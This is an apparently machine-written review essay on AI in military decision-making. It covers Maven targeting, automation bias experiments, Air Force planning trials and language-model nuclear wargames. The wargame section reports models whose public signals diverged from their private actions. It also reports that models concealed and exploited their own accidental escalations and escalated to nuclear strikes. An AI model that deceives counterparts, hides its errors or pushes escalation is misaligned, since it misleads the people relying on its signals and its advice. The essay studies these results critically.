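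Critics also disagree about the remedy. The article in War on the Rocks accepts that armed forces will want this speed and can't keep their present form of review, so it proposes using AI to argue against each recommendation. It also warns of a "triage trap", in which software determines which options a commander sees. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, proposes a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. The attacker would lose some of its speed advantage during a pause, but it would not be striking the remaining targets on a list while still finding out what was wrong with one entry.

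There is little evidence on whether AI targeting reduces civilian deaths. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which the monitoring group Airwars published in November, analyzed early American experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. Its main finding is that harm rose after the military introduced AI. This doesn't show that the software caused the increase, and the experiments long predate the system that Centcom used in Iran.

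### What Centcom and Palantir changed

In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that Centcom had changed its targeting procedures and was using AI more to verify intelligence. 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, a Russian summary, mentions dozens of adjustments to Maven, new public data sources for tracking where civilians are, and AI checks of additional data on how buildings are used. Palantir also built a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. One person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies.

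These changes give Maven something like the function that Centcom's staff had mistakenly believed it had. The public data may be the most valuable part, because a business listing or a recent image comes from outside the file and can contradict it. Software that only re-reads a stale file may find nothing wrong, since a stale file can still be consistent. NORAD's officers needed sensors that bypassed the suspect computer for the same reason. It is unclear whether the new checks also cover the disconnected tools where the analyst's 2019 note went unread.

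Reviewers now have good reason to expect the new function to warn them when an entry is out of date, so they may check entries without a warning less carefully, especially when short of time. How far that is justified depends on the share of outdated entries that the software misses, which neither Centcom nor Palantir has published. Some defence officials and experts privately warned that the chance of another strike like Minab was still high.

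## Experiments on AI advice and takeover under time pressure

Some Centcom staff relied on Maven for a check it wasn't performing. An inquiry can establish that this happened once, but not how often people accept a machine's mistakes or whether a deadline makes them do so more often. Experiments can measure both, because the researchers know the right answer and can choose when the machine will be wrong. But most of the volunteers are civilians, and the published trials with serving personnel have mainly measured the quality of the machines' plans.

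### Wrong answers from a chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments at the University of Pennsylvania with 1,372 people. Participants worked on seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

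Participants could consult GPT-4o in a chat window beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short, confident explanation each time.

The first experiment had 359 participants and no time limit. The 121 who worked without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. The others opened the chat window on slightly more than half of their puzzles. They got 71.0% right when the chatbot was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. When they opened the window and the chatbot was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time. Across all three experiments, participants did so 73.2% of the time.

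That figure somewhat exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have reached the tempting wrong answer by themselves. A fairer comparison is with people who had no chatbot, who were about 14 percentage points more accurate on the puzzles where it was wrong. Participants with access opened the chatbot window on only 53% of those puzzles. If it had no effect on the rest, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where they used it, which is still a large effect. People with access were also more confident in their answers (77% against 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

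### What a 30-second limit changed

In the second experiment, 228 people had 30 seconds for each puzzle and 257 had as long as they liked. Everyone had the chatbot for all but one puzzle.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the puzzle without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Right answers on the other puzzles | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Opened the chat window | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed a right answer after opening it | 80.3% | 67.4% |
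| Followed a wrong answer after opening it | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The time limit made people worse at the puzzles but barely changed how often they followed the chatbot's wrong answers. They followed its right answers less often, perhaps because some ran out of time after consulting it. The declines in following right and wrong answers didn't differ reliably.

Gupta (2026) gave a more alarming version of this result in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion article on military AI for Stanford's student newspaper. According to the article, the time limit roughly tripled the odds of giving in to a wrong AI answer rather than rejecting it. The figure comes from Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis of the three experiments, which compared people who adopted a wrong answer with people who rejected it and then solved the puzzle. That comparison leaves out people who rejected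 the chatbot's answer but gave a different wrong one.

The next table includes all three groups. The shares without a time limit are approximate figures calculated from the changes that Shaw and Nave report.

| Response to a wrong answer from the chatbot | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted it | About 76% | 80% |
| Rejected it and solved the puzzle | About 18% | 6% |
| Rejected it and gave another wrong answer | About 6% | 14% |

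The odds of adopting the wrong answer, compared with solving the puzzle, rose from about 4 to 1 to about 13 to 1, which is the tripling. But the share of people who adopted it rose by only about four points. The estimate of the tripling is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88, so the true effect could be close to nothing. (The 80% here doesn't match the 72.3% in the first table, presumably because the two analyses treat some cases, such as time-outs, differently.)

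The participants accepted most of the chatbot's wrong answers even with unlimited time. The deadline mainly took away their chance to find a better answer after rejecting the chatbot's. A crew could face the same difficulty, since an officer who distrusts a missile symbol still has to work out what the contact is.

Applying the percentages to a trained crew would be unwise because the participants had no training in the task and, in the first two experiments, no bonus for being right. In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and found out immediately whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants.

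Even with financial incentives and feedback, participants followed more than half of the AI's wrong answers. Those who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its errors, which suggests that crews taught to trust their system, as the Patriot crews of 2003 were, may be more prone to this mistake. Military crews have far stronger reasons to be right than the participants did, but they often get less feedback. An operator learns the result of a drill within minutes, while an officer who approves a strike may wait weeks to learn what was in the building.

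### Specialists, and people who know a little about AI

Expertise could make people more resistant to bad advice. Neerincx and colleagues point out that experienced people develop good shortcuts for making decisions quickly, so the effect of time pressure depends on a person's experience.

In a medical experiment reported in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), 28 pathology specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images with advice from an AI system. Each made ten estimates under time pressure and ten without it. The researchers scored reliance on the advice from 0, for ignoring it, to 1, for adopting it completely. Average reliance was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005).

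The effect is small in practice. A pathologist who first estimated 40% and then saw the AI suggest 60% would move to about 50% without time pressure and 51% with it. The pathologists' confidence hardly changed. The score also doesn't distinguish good advice from bad, and relying more on good advice would be an improvement. The pathologists had relevant expertise, as a radar operator would, but they could choose a number between their own estimate and the AI's, whereas a missile crew has to either fire or hold fire.

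A survey experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn came closer to a military decision. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave a first answer, and some then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers recorded whether participants changed their answers.

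People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the machine's advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Whether people switched also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

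If the same curve holds for military staff, a short introduction to an AI tool could make them more likely to accept its errors than no introduction at all. The researchers compared people who already had AI experience with people who didn't, and those groups may differ in other ways, so the experiment can't show this effect directly. The participants were also members of the public answering a survey, and a trained air-defence operator knows far more about aircraft than they do, regardless of how much she knows about AI.

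### Taking back the controls

A person who receives advice has to decide what to do with it, while a person who takes over has to act on a situation she may not have been following. Most takeover experiments use driving simulators, in which the car drives itself until it alerts the driver to take over.

The usual measure, takeover time, runs from the car's request that the driver take over to the driver's first response, such as braking or steering. Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (2019) and found an average of a little under three seconds. Other researchers have measured what happens after that first response, or how long a person needs to understand the traffic.

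Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, switched off the automation in a driving simulator and tracked drivers' steering and eye movements. Drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to hold a steady position in the lane, whether the automation switched off at regular intervals or because they had looked away from the road. Their steering was steadier, though, when the switch was predictable.

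In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then had them place the other cars on a plan of the road and judge their speeds. People placed the cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds. Their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

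| What the person has regained | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| A first response at the controls | Under 3 seconds on average |
| Knowledge of where the other cars are | 7 to 12 seconds |
| Knowledge of how fast they are moving | At least 20 seconds |
| A steady position in the lane | 35 to 40 seconds |

These times come from different experiments, so they can't be added together or treated as one driver's progress. The first row is a poor measure of readiness because turning the wheel shows only that the driver has responded, and she may be turning it towards a car she hasn't noticed. The driving researchers' usual measure would also count the handoff on the McCain as a successful takeover, because the sailors in aft steering took control as ordered, even though the rudder order was set towards the tanker.

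The average is also misleading because many of the studies used emergencies, which force drivers to respond quickly. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to take over when nothing was wrong. These drivers took considerably longer than those in the earlier studies, especially if they had been reading a magazine, and the slowest took more than 20 seconds. An engineer who allowed only the average three seconds for a handoff would leave many drivers short of time.

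A driver who takes over from automation may steer badly at first, even while looking at the road. Gupta cites Stanford research in which people needed time to readapt their steering.

The number of seconds drivers need won't carry over to a missile crew. Crews train for their task and can divide it among several people, which should make them faster. But an operator has to remember or look up what each symbol means, whereas a driver can see the road directly. The order of recovery, in which people can act before they understand the situation, seems more likely to carry over, because pressing a button is easier than working out whether it is the right one. A crew's time budget therefore has to include time to understand the situation again.

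### The US Air Force's planning experiments

The case for machine help under time pressure is strongest in planning. In April 2025, the US Air Force began a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. Software teams build prototypes over about two weeks, and military operators work with them on simulated battles.

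The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes the second experiment, held that July. The software produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams, with accuracy "on par with human performance". In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid. The Air Force projects that a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%.

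Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At ten seconds per solution, an officer would need 50 minutes to read the roughly 300 solutions to a single problem. If 70% were valid, 90 of the 300 would be invalid. That many options are useful only if something else sorts them, and the commander then depends on the sorting as well.

The third experiment, DASH 3, took place in Las Vegas in September 2025 with operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Its problems included planning an airstrike, finding new bases for aircraft and protecting a disabled ship. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports the results for the Air Force:

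| | People | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under a minute |
| Share that were viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

The Air Force also describes the machines as "up to 90% faster", which would mean about two minutes, so its figures are slightly inconsistent, though the gap is very large either way. But the quality comparison is between typical human performance and the best of several tools, and Henley gives no share for the others. The team saw no hallucinations (invented content). Judging by the headline of The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the second experiment may have produced some.

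All these figures come from the service that sponsors the work and wants the software. However, the officer in charge, Colonel John Ohlund, acknowledged the limits of the comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training, with an hour to solve them. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships and electronic signals. One participant was a junior airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

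The people and the machines received the same briefing, about 20 pages that included tables of missiles and jammers. People forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure. Even experienced staff couldn't rely on what they knew, because the data were unclassified stand-ins for the figures operators normally use. The company behind the 97% result had reworked the briefing for its software by standardising the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written passages, and there may not be time to do that during an attack.

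DASH 3 therefore shows that a well-prepared tool can beat people at a task that requires absorbing a lot of unfamiliar information quickly. It is weaker evidence about experienced crews doing their usual job with their usual data. The weather was also artificial, since organisers manually announced airfield closures and delays. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a unit can carry out.

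The published results also don't show whether the operators could recognise the machine's bad plans, which matters most at a handoff. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. It is encouraging that she noticed it was incomplete. Henley reports that trust in the tools grew during the experiment, but that is an improvement only if people can also tell when the tool is wrong. The organisers could have tested this by planting faulty plans among the good ones, as Shaw and Nave did with their chatbot's answers.

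Later trials have added little public data. A larger experiment followed in May 2026. Host (2026) reports in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* that Ohlund told DefenseScoop the early trends "strongly mirror our previous successes" but that analysis was continuing. A more recent sprint put a Space Force member in charge of a mixed crew and collected data on workload. Officials say in ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* that good tools can free an operator's attention, but the article doesn't give planning times or the share of plans that were usable.

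The Royal Australian Air Force has also publicised a coalition trial in which AI cut planning time from minutes to seconds. This trial is probably DASH 3, so it shouldn't count as a second success.

### "The machine said it was okay"

Evidence from the US Army War College shows what can happen when a staff starts from a machine's plan. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame on 18 July 2025, during a course for officers who serve on the staffs of large regional commands. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI tool that ran GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using it because of problems in earlier games. As soon as the organisers allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a solution.

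Donovan's plan looked sound but ignored limits on the available resources. The team built on it for half an hour before realising this. Even then, one member defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to whatever starting point one is given. It can resemble automation bias, but the two would call for different precautions. An anchored team would have trouble letting go of a first plan whether it came from an AI system or a colleague, so it would do better to sketch its own plan before looking at anyone else's. Time pressure may make it harder to let go, since Neerincx and colleagues report that stress increases people's commitment to their initial choices and that groups in a hurry tend to seek agreement.

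In another exercise that month, student strategists prepared a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Taiwan didn't appear in any of their proposals or in Donovan's output. The exercise shows that a machine working from the same material as the staff may overlook the same things. Wilcox and Metcalf's conclusion that language models can't reason about situations without precedent is much too broad, because the students also missed Taiwan, which neither the scenario nor their papers had mentioned. The students' final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so in this case they didn't simply adopt its advice.

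Wilcox and Metcalf describe their evidence as "anecdotal and experiential". They report one incident from each exercise and no measured comparison with teams that worked without the tool. GPT-4o was more than a year old at the time, and newer models may handle resource limits better. But the participants were military professionals doing staff work, which makes the account more relevant to a headquarters than studies that use puzzles. It also comes from inside the Army, which had little to gain from publicising the failure.

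### When the help is worth having

The planning trials had different results partly because the tools started with different material. The best tool in DASH 3 used data that people had checked and its developers had formatted for it, and the Air Force then assessed its plans. At the War College, a general-purpose model produced a plausible plan, and the team began to use the plan before anyone had checked it against the available resources.

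The puzzle experiments help to show how reliable an adviser has to be. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25.2 points when it was right and lowered it by 14.3 when it was wrong. If *p* is the share of its answers that are right, access improves the average result when

25.2 × *p* > 14.3 × (1 − *p*)

which is true whenever *p* is above about 36%. So people were better off with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than with none. The same was true under the 30-second limit, when they got 38.9% of puzzles right with access and 32.6% without it. On puzzles this hard, even a mediocre adviser helps on average.

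But an average counts every mistake equally. A crew that wrongly holds fire may lose a ship, and one that wrongly fires may kill all 290 people on an airliner. If the mistakes an adviser causes are ten times as harmful as those it prevents, the 14.3 in the formula becomes 143, and the adviser has to be right about 85% of the time to be worth having. If the mistakes it causes are less harmful than those it prevents, the threshold falls below 36%. These numbers apply only to the puzzles, but the calculation would be much the same for a weapon system if anyone had measured how its crew responds to right and wrong advice.

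The tools in DASH 3 also saved about 18 minutes per problem. A staff could spend ten of those minutes looking for flaws in a plan and still finish about eight minutes sooner than people working without the tools. Participants in the puzzle experiments who had no time limit could also have checked the chatbot's answers, but they accepted its wrong answers about three-quarters of the time.

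## Crisis games in which people and machines read each other's signals

In those experiments, the AI adviser and the person it advised were on the same side. In a crisis between two states, each side also has to interpret the moves of an opponent who may be bluffing. A signal is a move or statement that one government makes to change what another expects it to do, and it works only if the other government reads it as intended.

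Suppose a government wants to calm a dispute, so its navy withdraws a crewed destroyer from the disputed waters and sends an uncrewed boat in its place. From what it can see, the other side may reasonably conclude that the navy is getting its sailors out of the way before an attack, or that it no longer cares enough about these waters to risk anyone's life.

Partners would clear this up by asking each other, but an opponent's answer is worth much less, because a government planning an attack would also say it only wanted calm. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes deterrence as bargaining through threats and commitments, in which restraint becomes harder to encourage the less each side knows about the other's strength and resolve. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the strategist Thomas Schelling argued that a credible threat depends on communicating resolve and limiting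 one's own freedom to back down. Unlike an uncrewed boat, a crewed ship does some of this by being there, because its government would find it hard to ignore the deaths of its sailors.

### RAND's wargame

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak, Button and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame set in a future East Asia where China, the United States and American allies had large numbers of autonomous systems. Junichi Fukuda described the game move by move in a December 2020 article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation.

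Players could set how much autonomy their systems had. Japan and the United States, playing against China, mostly left decisions to people and sent machines to the front. China left many decisions to AI, including a central decision-support system called Laoshi, but still had crews aboard much of its fleet.

The middle column of the table is partly an interpretation, because players' intentions are harder to establish than their moves.

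| Move | Apparent meaning | How the other side took it |
|---|---|---|
| Japan and the US hold exercises near the Senkaku Islands, with their warships' missile defences fully autonomous | We are ready to defend these islands | China simply watches |
| An AI system directs one Chinese destroyer to blockade one Japanese port | Unclear | The US is bewildered and sees no point in it |
| China's campaign against shipping sinks an uncrewed cargo ship, and China then shoots down uncrewed anti-submarine aircraft | Pressure at low risk, since nobody has died | Japan and the US find it unacceptable and sink a crewed submarine |

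The submarine's crew were the first people to die. China responded by firing missiles at the Japanese and American fleets. The fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

RAND found that players used autonomy settings to signal resolve. This seems a poor way to do it, because a warship looks the same from outside whether or not its missile defences need a person's approval to fire. An opponent can learn the setting only by being told and believing it, yet the setting greatly affects what happens next, as it did with the Patriot batteries in 2003.

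The one-ship blockade raises a harder problem, because the Americans may have been looking for a meaning that no one intended. If a machine chooses a move and can't explain it, the people on its own side may not know what the move was supposed to convey.

RAND calls the report exploratory and draws limited conclusions from the game. The speed of autonomous systems did lead to inadvertent escalation. Crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but replacing them with uncrewed systems may not look like a weaker security commitment. Both could be true if opponents and allies pay attention to different things. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals meant to de-escalate.

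According to Fukuda, RAND thought escalation least likely where people decide and machines are exposed to attack, and most likely where machines decide and people are exposed. One game is weak evidence for this, and the side with machines deciding had also begun by declaring that it would impose its will on the region, which might have led to a fight under any arrangement of people and machines. Neither account mentions a working AI system among the players, so the odd blockade was presumably a person's guess at what an AI would do. The game is better evidence about how people react to a move they can't interpret than about how machines behave.

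### Language models as players

Later researchers used real models as players. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reported the result that most later work responds to. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) describes how five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2 and Llama-2 Chat) faced fictional crises resembling Russia's invasion of Ukraine or China's threat to Taiwan. Almost all of them tended to escalate, in some cases as far as launching nuclear weapons. This finding concerns the models' choices and does not establish whether they misunderstood one another. All five models are now several generations old.

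*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national-security experts in a two-move game about a crisis between the United States and China. Simulated and human teams agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. They differed systematically on the rest, by an amount that depended on the model.

The simulated teams' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers had the model write out a discussion among the players or simply state what the team would do. The written discussions contained little real interaction, and the models couldn't reproduce the effects of players' backgrounds and preferences. Payne summarises the study as finding models significantly more aggressive than the experts. That may be right on average, but the gap changes with how researchers prompt the model, so it isn't a fixed property of the model.

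### What the models announced and what they did

Payne's own study is more directly about signals. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. The seven scenarios ranged from a test of an alliance to an attempt to overthrow the player's government. Nine games had no deadline before turn 40, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

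On every turn, a model wrote an assessment of the situation and then a forecast of its rival's next action. After that, it chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. It picked from 30 options, described in words, that ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and population centres. Payne gave each option a value between −95 and 1000 but didn't show the models these values.

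Both sides moved at the same time, and each saw the other's signal only afterwards, alongside the other's actual move. A signal therefore couldn't warn a rival about the move it announced, and could only add to a record of whether that player did what it had signaled. So the games test how well a model interprets a rival's reputation, which is only part of what a government does when it receives a warning from an ambassador.

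| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched the signal | 71.7% | 50.0% | 75.3% |
| Action went further than the signal | 17.8% | 24.2% | 9.9% |
| Action fell short of the signal | 10.5% | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Forecast of the rival was close | 66% | 51% | 59% |
| Average error in forecasts | 6 points too high | 55 points too high | 43 points too low |

"Matched" and "close" both mean within 50 points, which makes the percentages less informative than they look. Most conventional options are 10 points apart, so a model that announced large-scale exercises (40) and then launched a full-scale assault (80) would count as having matched its action to its signal, though few governments would see it that way. Most nuclear options are 75 points or more apart, so a difference of one step usually counts as a mismatch.

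The test for whether actions match signals affects Payne's most striking claim, that Claude built up trust at low stakes and then deceived its rivals at high ones. Below 200 points, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time. Between 200 and 500, 70% of its actions went further than it had announced. But the test is stricter in that range, and Payne seems to have sorted the turns by how far the action went. Turns selected for a high action will tend to have a signal lower than the action.

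Some of the jumps were still enormous. On one turn Claude announced that it would deploy tactical nuclear weapons forward (175) but instead threatened the rival's major cities (850). Payne quotes Claude's private reasoning from that turn as an admission of the strategy. In that passage, however, Claude explains why it went above the action it expected from its rival and doesn't mention going above its own signal. It is fairly clear that Claude's signals were unreliable at this level, but the case that it was cunning is weaker.

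### Three turns between GPT-5.2 and Gemini

One exchange shows how a misreading can build up. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were playing a scenario in which the loser's regime would fall. The game would end at turn 20 with a win for whoever held more territory, and GPT-5.2 was behind.

| Turn | GPT-5.2's signal | GPT-5.2's action |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Deploy tactical nuclear weapons forward (175) | The same |
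| 18 | Nuclear threat against the rival's forces (350) | Major conventional operations (80) |
| 19 | Multiple tactical nuclear strikes (725) | Chose the same, but the game's accident rule turned it into all-out nuclear war (1000) |

The key signal was the nuclear threat that GPT-5.2 made on turn 18 and didn't carry out. Payne doesn't quote the model's reasoning for that turn, so the purpose of the threat is unknown. Gemini treated it as another bluff, writing that its opponent had "a consistent pattern of 'say-do' gaps" and predicting an all-out conventional effort on turn 19.

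GPT-5.2, meanwhile, predicted that Gemini would expand its own use of nuclear weapons. It chose tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets" to force a halt before turn 20 without provoking attacks on either homeland. The accident rule then raised this by three steps to an attack on the capital and population centres. If the game had continued, Gemini could not have told that its rival had chosen a smaller attack.

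Payne argues that GPT-5.2 used its reputation for restraint against Gemini. These turns don't support this very well. GPT-5.2's signal on turn 19 matched the action it chose, and the reasoning Payne quotes is about responding to a nuclear attack it expected and contains nothing about catching Gemini off guard.

A simpler explanation is that GPT-5.2's restraint depended on there being another turn, and Gemini extrapolated from that restraint without allowing for this. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In another game with a deadline, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but still forecast only a threat.

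The deadline here was set in turns. It made holding back on the last turns equivalent to losing, but it didn't limit the models' time to think, as a five-minute deadline would for a ship's crew. The models' "intentions" are what they wrote in private. Payne had them write their assessments before they chose, but that doesn't prove the written reasons produced the choice.

### Accidents that nobody explained

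Any action at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of going one to three steps further than the player chose. This happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. Only the player whose move had gone wrong knew it was an accident. The prompts suggested that this player consider telling its rival, but no model did.

Some models tried to exploit the confusion. GPT-5.2 wrote that one of its own accidents had opened a "'madman' window", because Claude might now see GPT-5.2 as unpredictable. Models generally treated their rivals' accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude's signals were unreliable and attributed this to a "consistent escalation bias".

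Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, which means explaining what others do by their character and overlooking their circumstances. How much of an error it was depends on how many of the moves that overshot a signal were accidents. Payne's percentages imply about 105 overshoots of 50 points or more. Accidents could account for up to 44% of the overshoots if that count includes them, and at most 30% if it doesn't. So a model that assumed intent would have been right more often than not, but wrong often enough to matter when the move was a nuclear strike.

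The officers who caught the false warnings of 1979 to 1983 could telephone colleagues who had other data. In these games, only the opponent could correct the mistake, and it had something to gain by keeping quiet. A real government might be more willing to explain an accident, since it would suffer the retaliation. Its opponent would still have to believe the explanation, and a record of broken signals would make that harder.

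### The rules, the prompts and the human players

Payne's rules reward escalation. On each turn, the side that takes the more escalatory action generally gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and enough territory wins the game. No model chose any of the eight conciliatory options. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming", but under these rules a concession gives up territory unless the rival concedes at least as much. Some scenarios also encourage escalation. In one, the player is told that "success requires decisive nuclear action", and, unsurprisingly, two of the three all-out nuclear attacks in the tournament came in that scenario.

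*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) gives some evidence that the structure of a game affects whether models escalate. League and Dawson ran three versions of a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. In the first, the models set their own aims and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. Next, the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war, without demonstrations. Then they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

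League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and don't name the model. They also let players describe their moves freely, whereas Payne had them choose from a menu, and they say they can't tell which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to find out. But the game's structure can't be the whole explanation, because games with the same rules escalated differently in Payne's alliance scenario. A game between Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

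Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, look for the cause in the models' training data. Published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than how to back down. Governments also publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, while records of the private meetings where officials doubt their own threats rarely end up in training data. If Panda and Reddie are right, models have learned mostly from public threats and seen little of the private doubt behind them. They would then tend to take threats too literally, which fits Gemini's tendency to overestimate its rivals but not GPT-5.2's tendency to underestimate them. The explanation is plausible, but neither they nor anyone else in this debate has tested it.

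AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites laws and international agreements against fully autonomous nuclear decisions, and Payne agrees that no one proposes to let a language model make them. This is a good reason not to treat the games as forecasts of a war, but it is less reassuring about using models for advice. Staffs already use models in planning exercises, and an officer who can ask for a plan can also ask what an opponent meant by withdrawing a destroyer.

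Human players also escalate. Those in RAND's game went from a naval exercise to a missile attack on two fleets. League and Dawson note that wargames give players a strong bias towards action, and Panda and Reddie say that, at least anecdotally, players also overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95% of games but had no human players to compare with the models, so the result can't show that models are more warlike than people would have been under the same rules. It also comes from only 21 games, and Payne expected newer versions to replace all three models soon.

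### Misreading and escalating are different failures

A player can understand an opponent perfectly and still escalate. Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the rival backed down on the next turn after only 27% of them. That low figure doesn't by itself show a breakdown in communication, because a rival that ignored a threat may have understood it and decided to take the risk.

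The games in which a model played itself also show that believing an opponent's signals is compatible with both nuclear escalation and very little escalation. Copies of Claude rated each other's signals as highly credible, and their game reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. Copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible, and their game lasted all 40 turns with hardly any escalation. These were single games in different scenarios, so they prove little about either model.

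The forecasts are better evidence of misreading, because Payne could compare each one with what the rival did. GPT-5.2 expected too much restraint and Gemini too much aggression, although both were playing a game that favoured escalation. GPT-5.2 also misjudged Claude's motives. It attributed Claude's habit of going further than it signalled to "poor self-calibration", as if Claude couldn't control its moves. Whether or not Claude meant to deceive, its private reasoning shows that it accepted the risk of escalation in order to win.

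League and Dawson found a cruder misreading in some Napoleonic wargames, where the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of the state of the game. A model that repeats history this way isn't interpreting its opponent's moves, so its answer to a question about them would be worthless, however well written.

These results mostly concern models reading other models. A game that George Mason University's National Security Institute helped host in December 2023 came closer to having people and models read each other. The institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) describes a human team playing China that responded turn by turn to two American councils, one of people and one of AI, and treated each separately. With this setup, researchers could ask the human team after every move what it thought the other side had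 meant, and compare the answer with what the people or the model had written down beforehand.

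## Design measures that have been tested

A design measure helps a crew facing an approaching contact only if it exposes a misunderstanding before the crew runs out of time. The US Navy tested such measures with experienced officers in the 1990s, and Army laboratories, hospitals and universities have tested others since. Most of the military trials were small, and they generally measured teamwork or speed rather than shots at the wrong target.

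### A display that lists the evidence against

The Navy began its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme after the Vincennes shot down Flight 655. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the display that the programme built and a trial of it with eight teams of expert officers.

The researchers had first watched experienced officers use the existing consoles in simulated peacekeeping missions. Under pressure, the officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered a descending aircraft as a climbing one, and attached one aircraft's history to another. Some kept their first judgement of a contact for the whole scenario, whatever they learned later.

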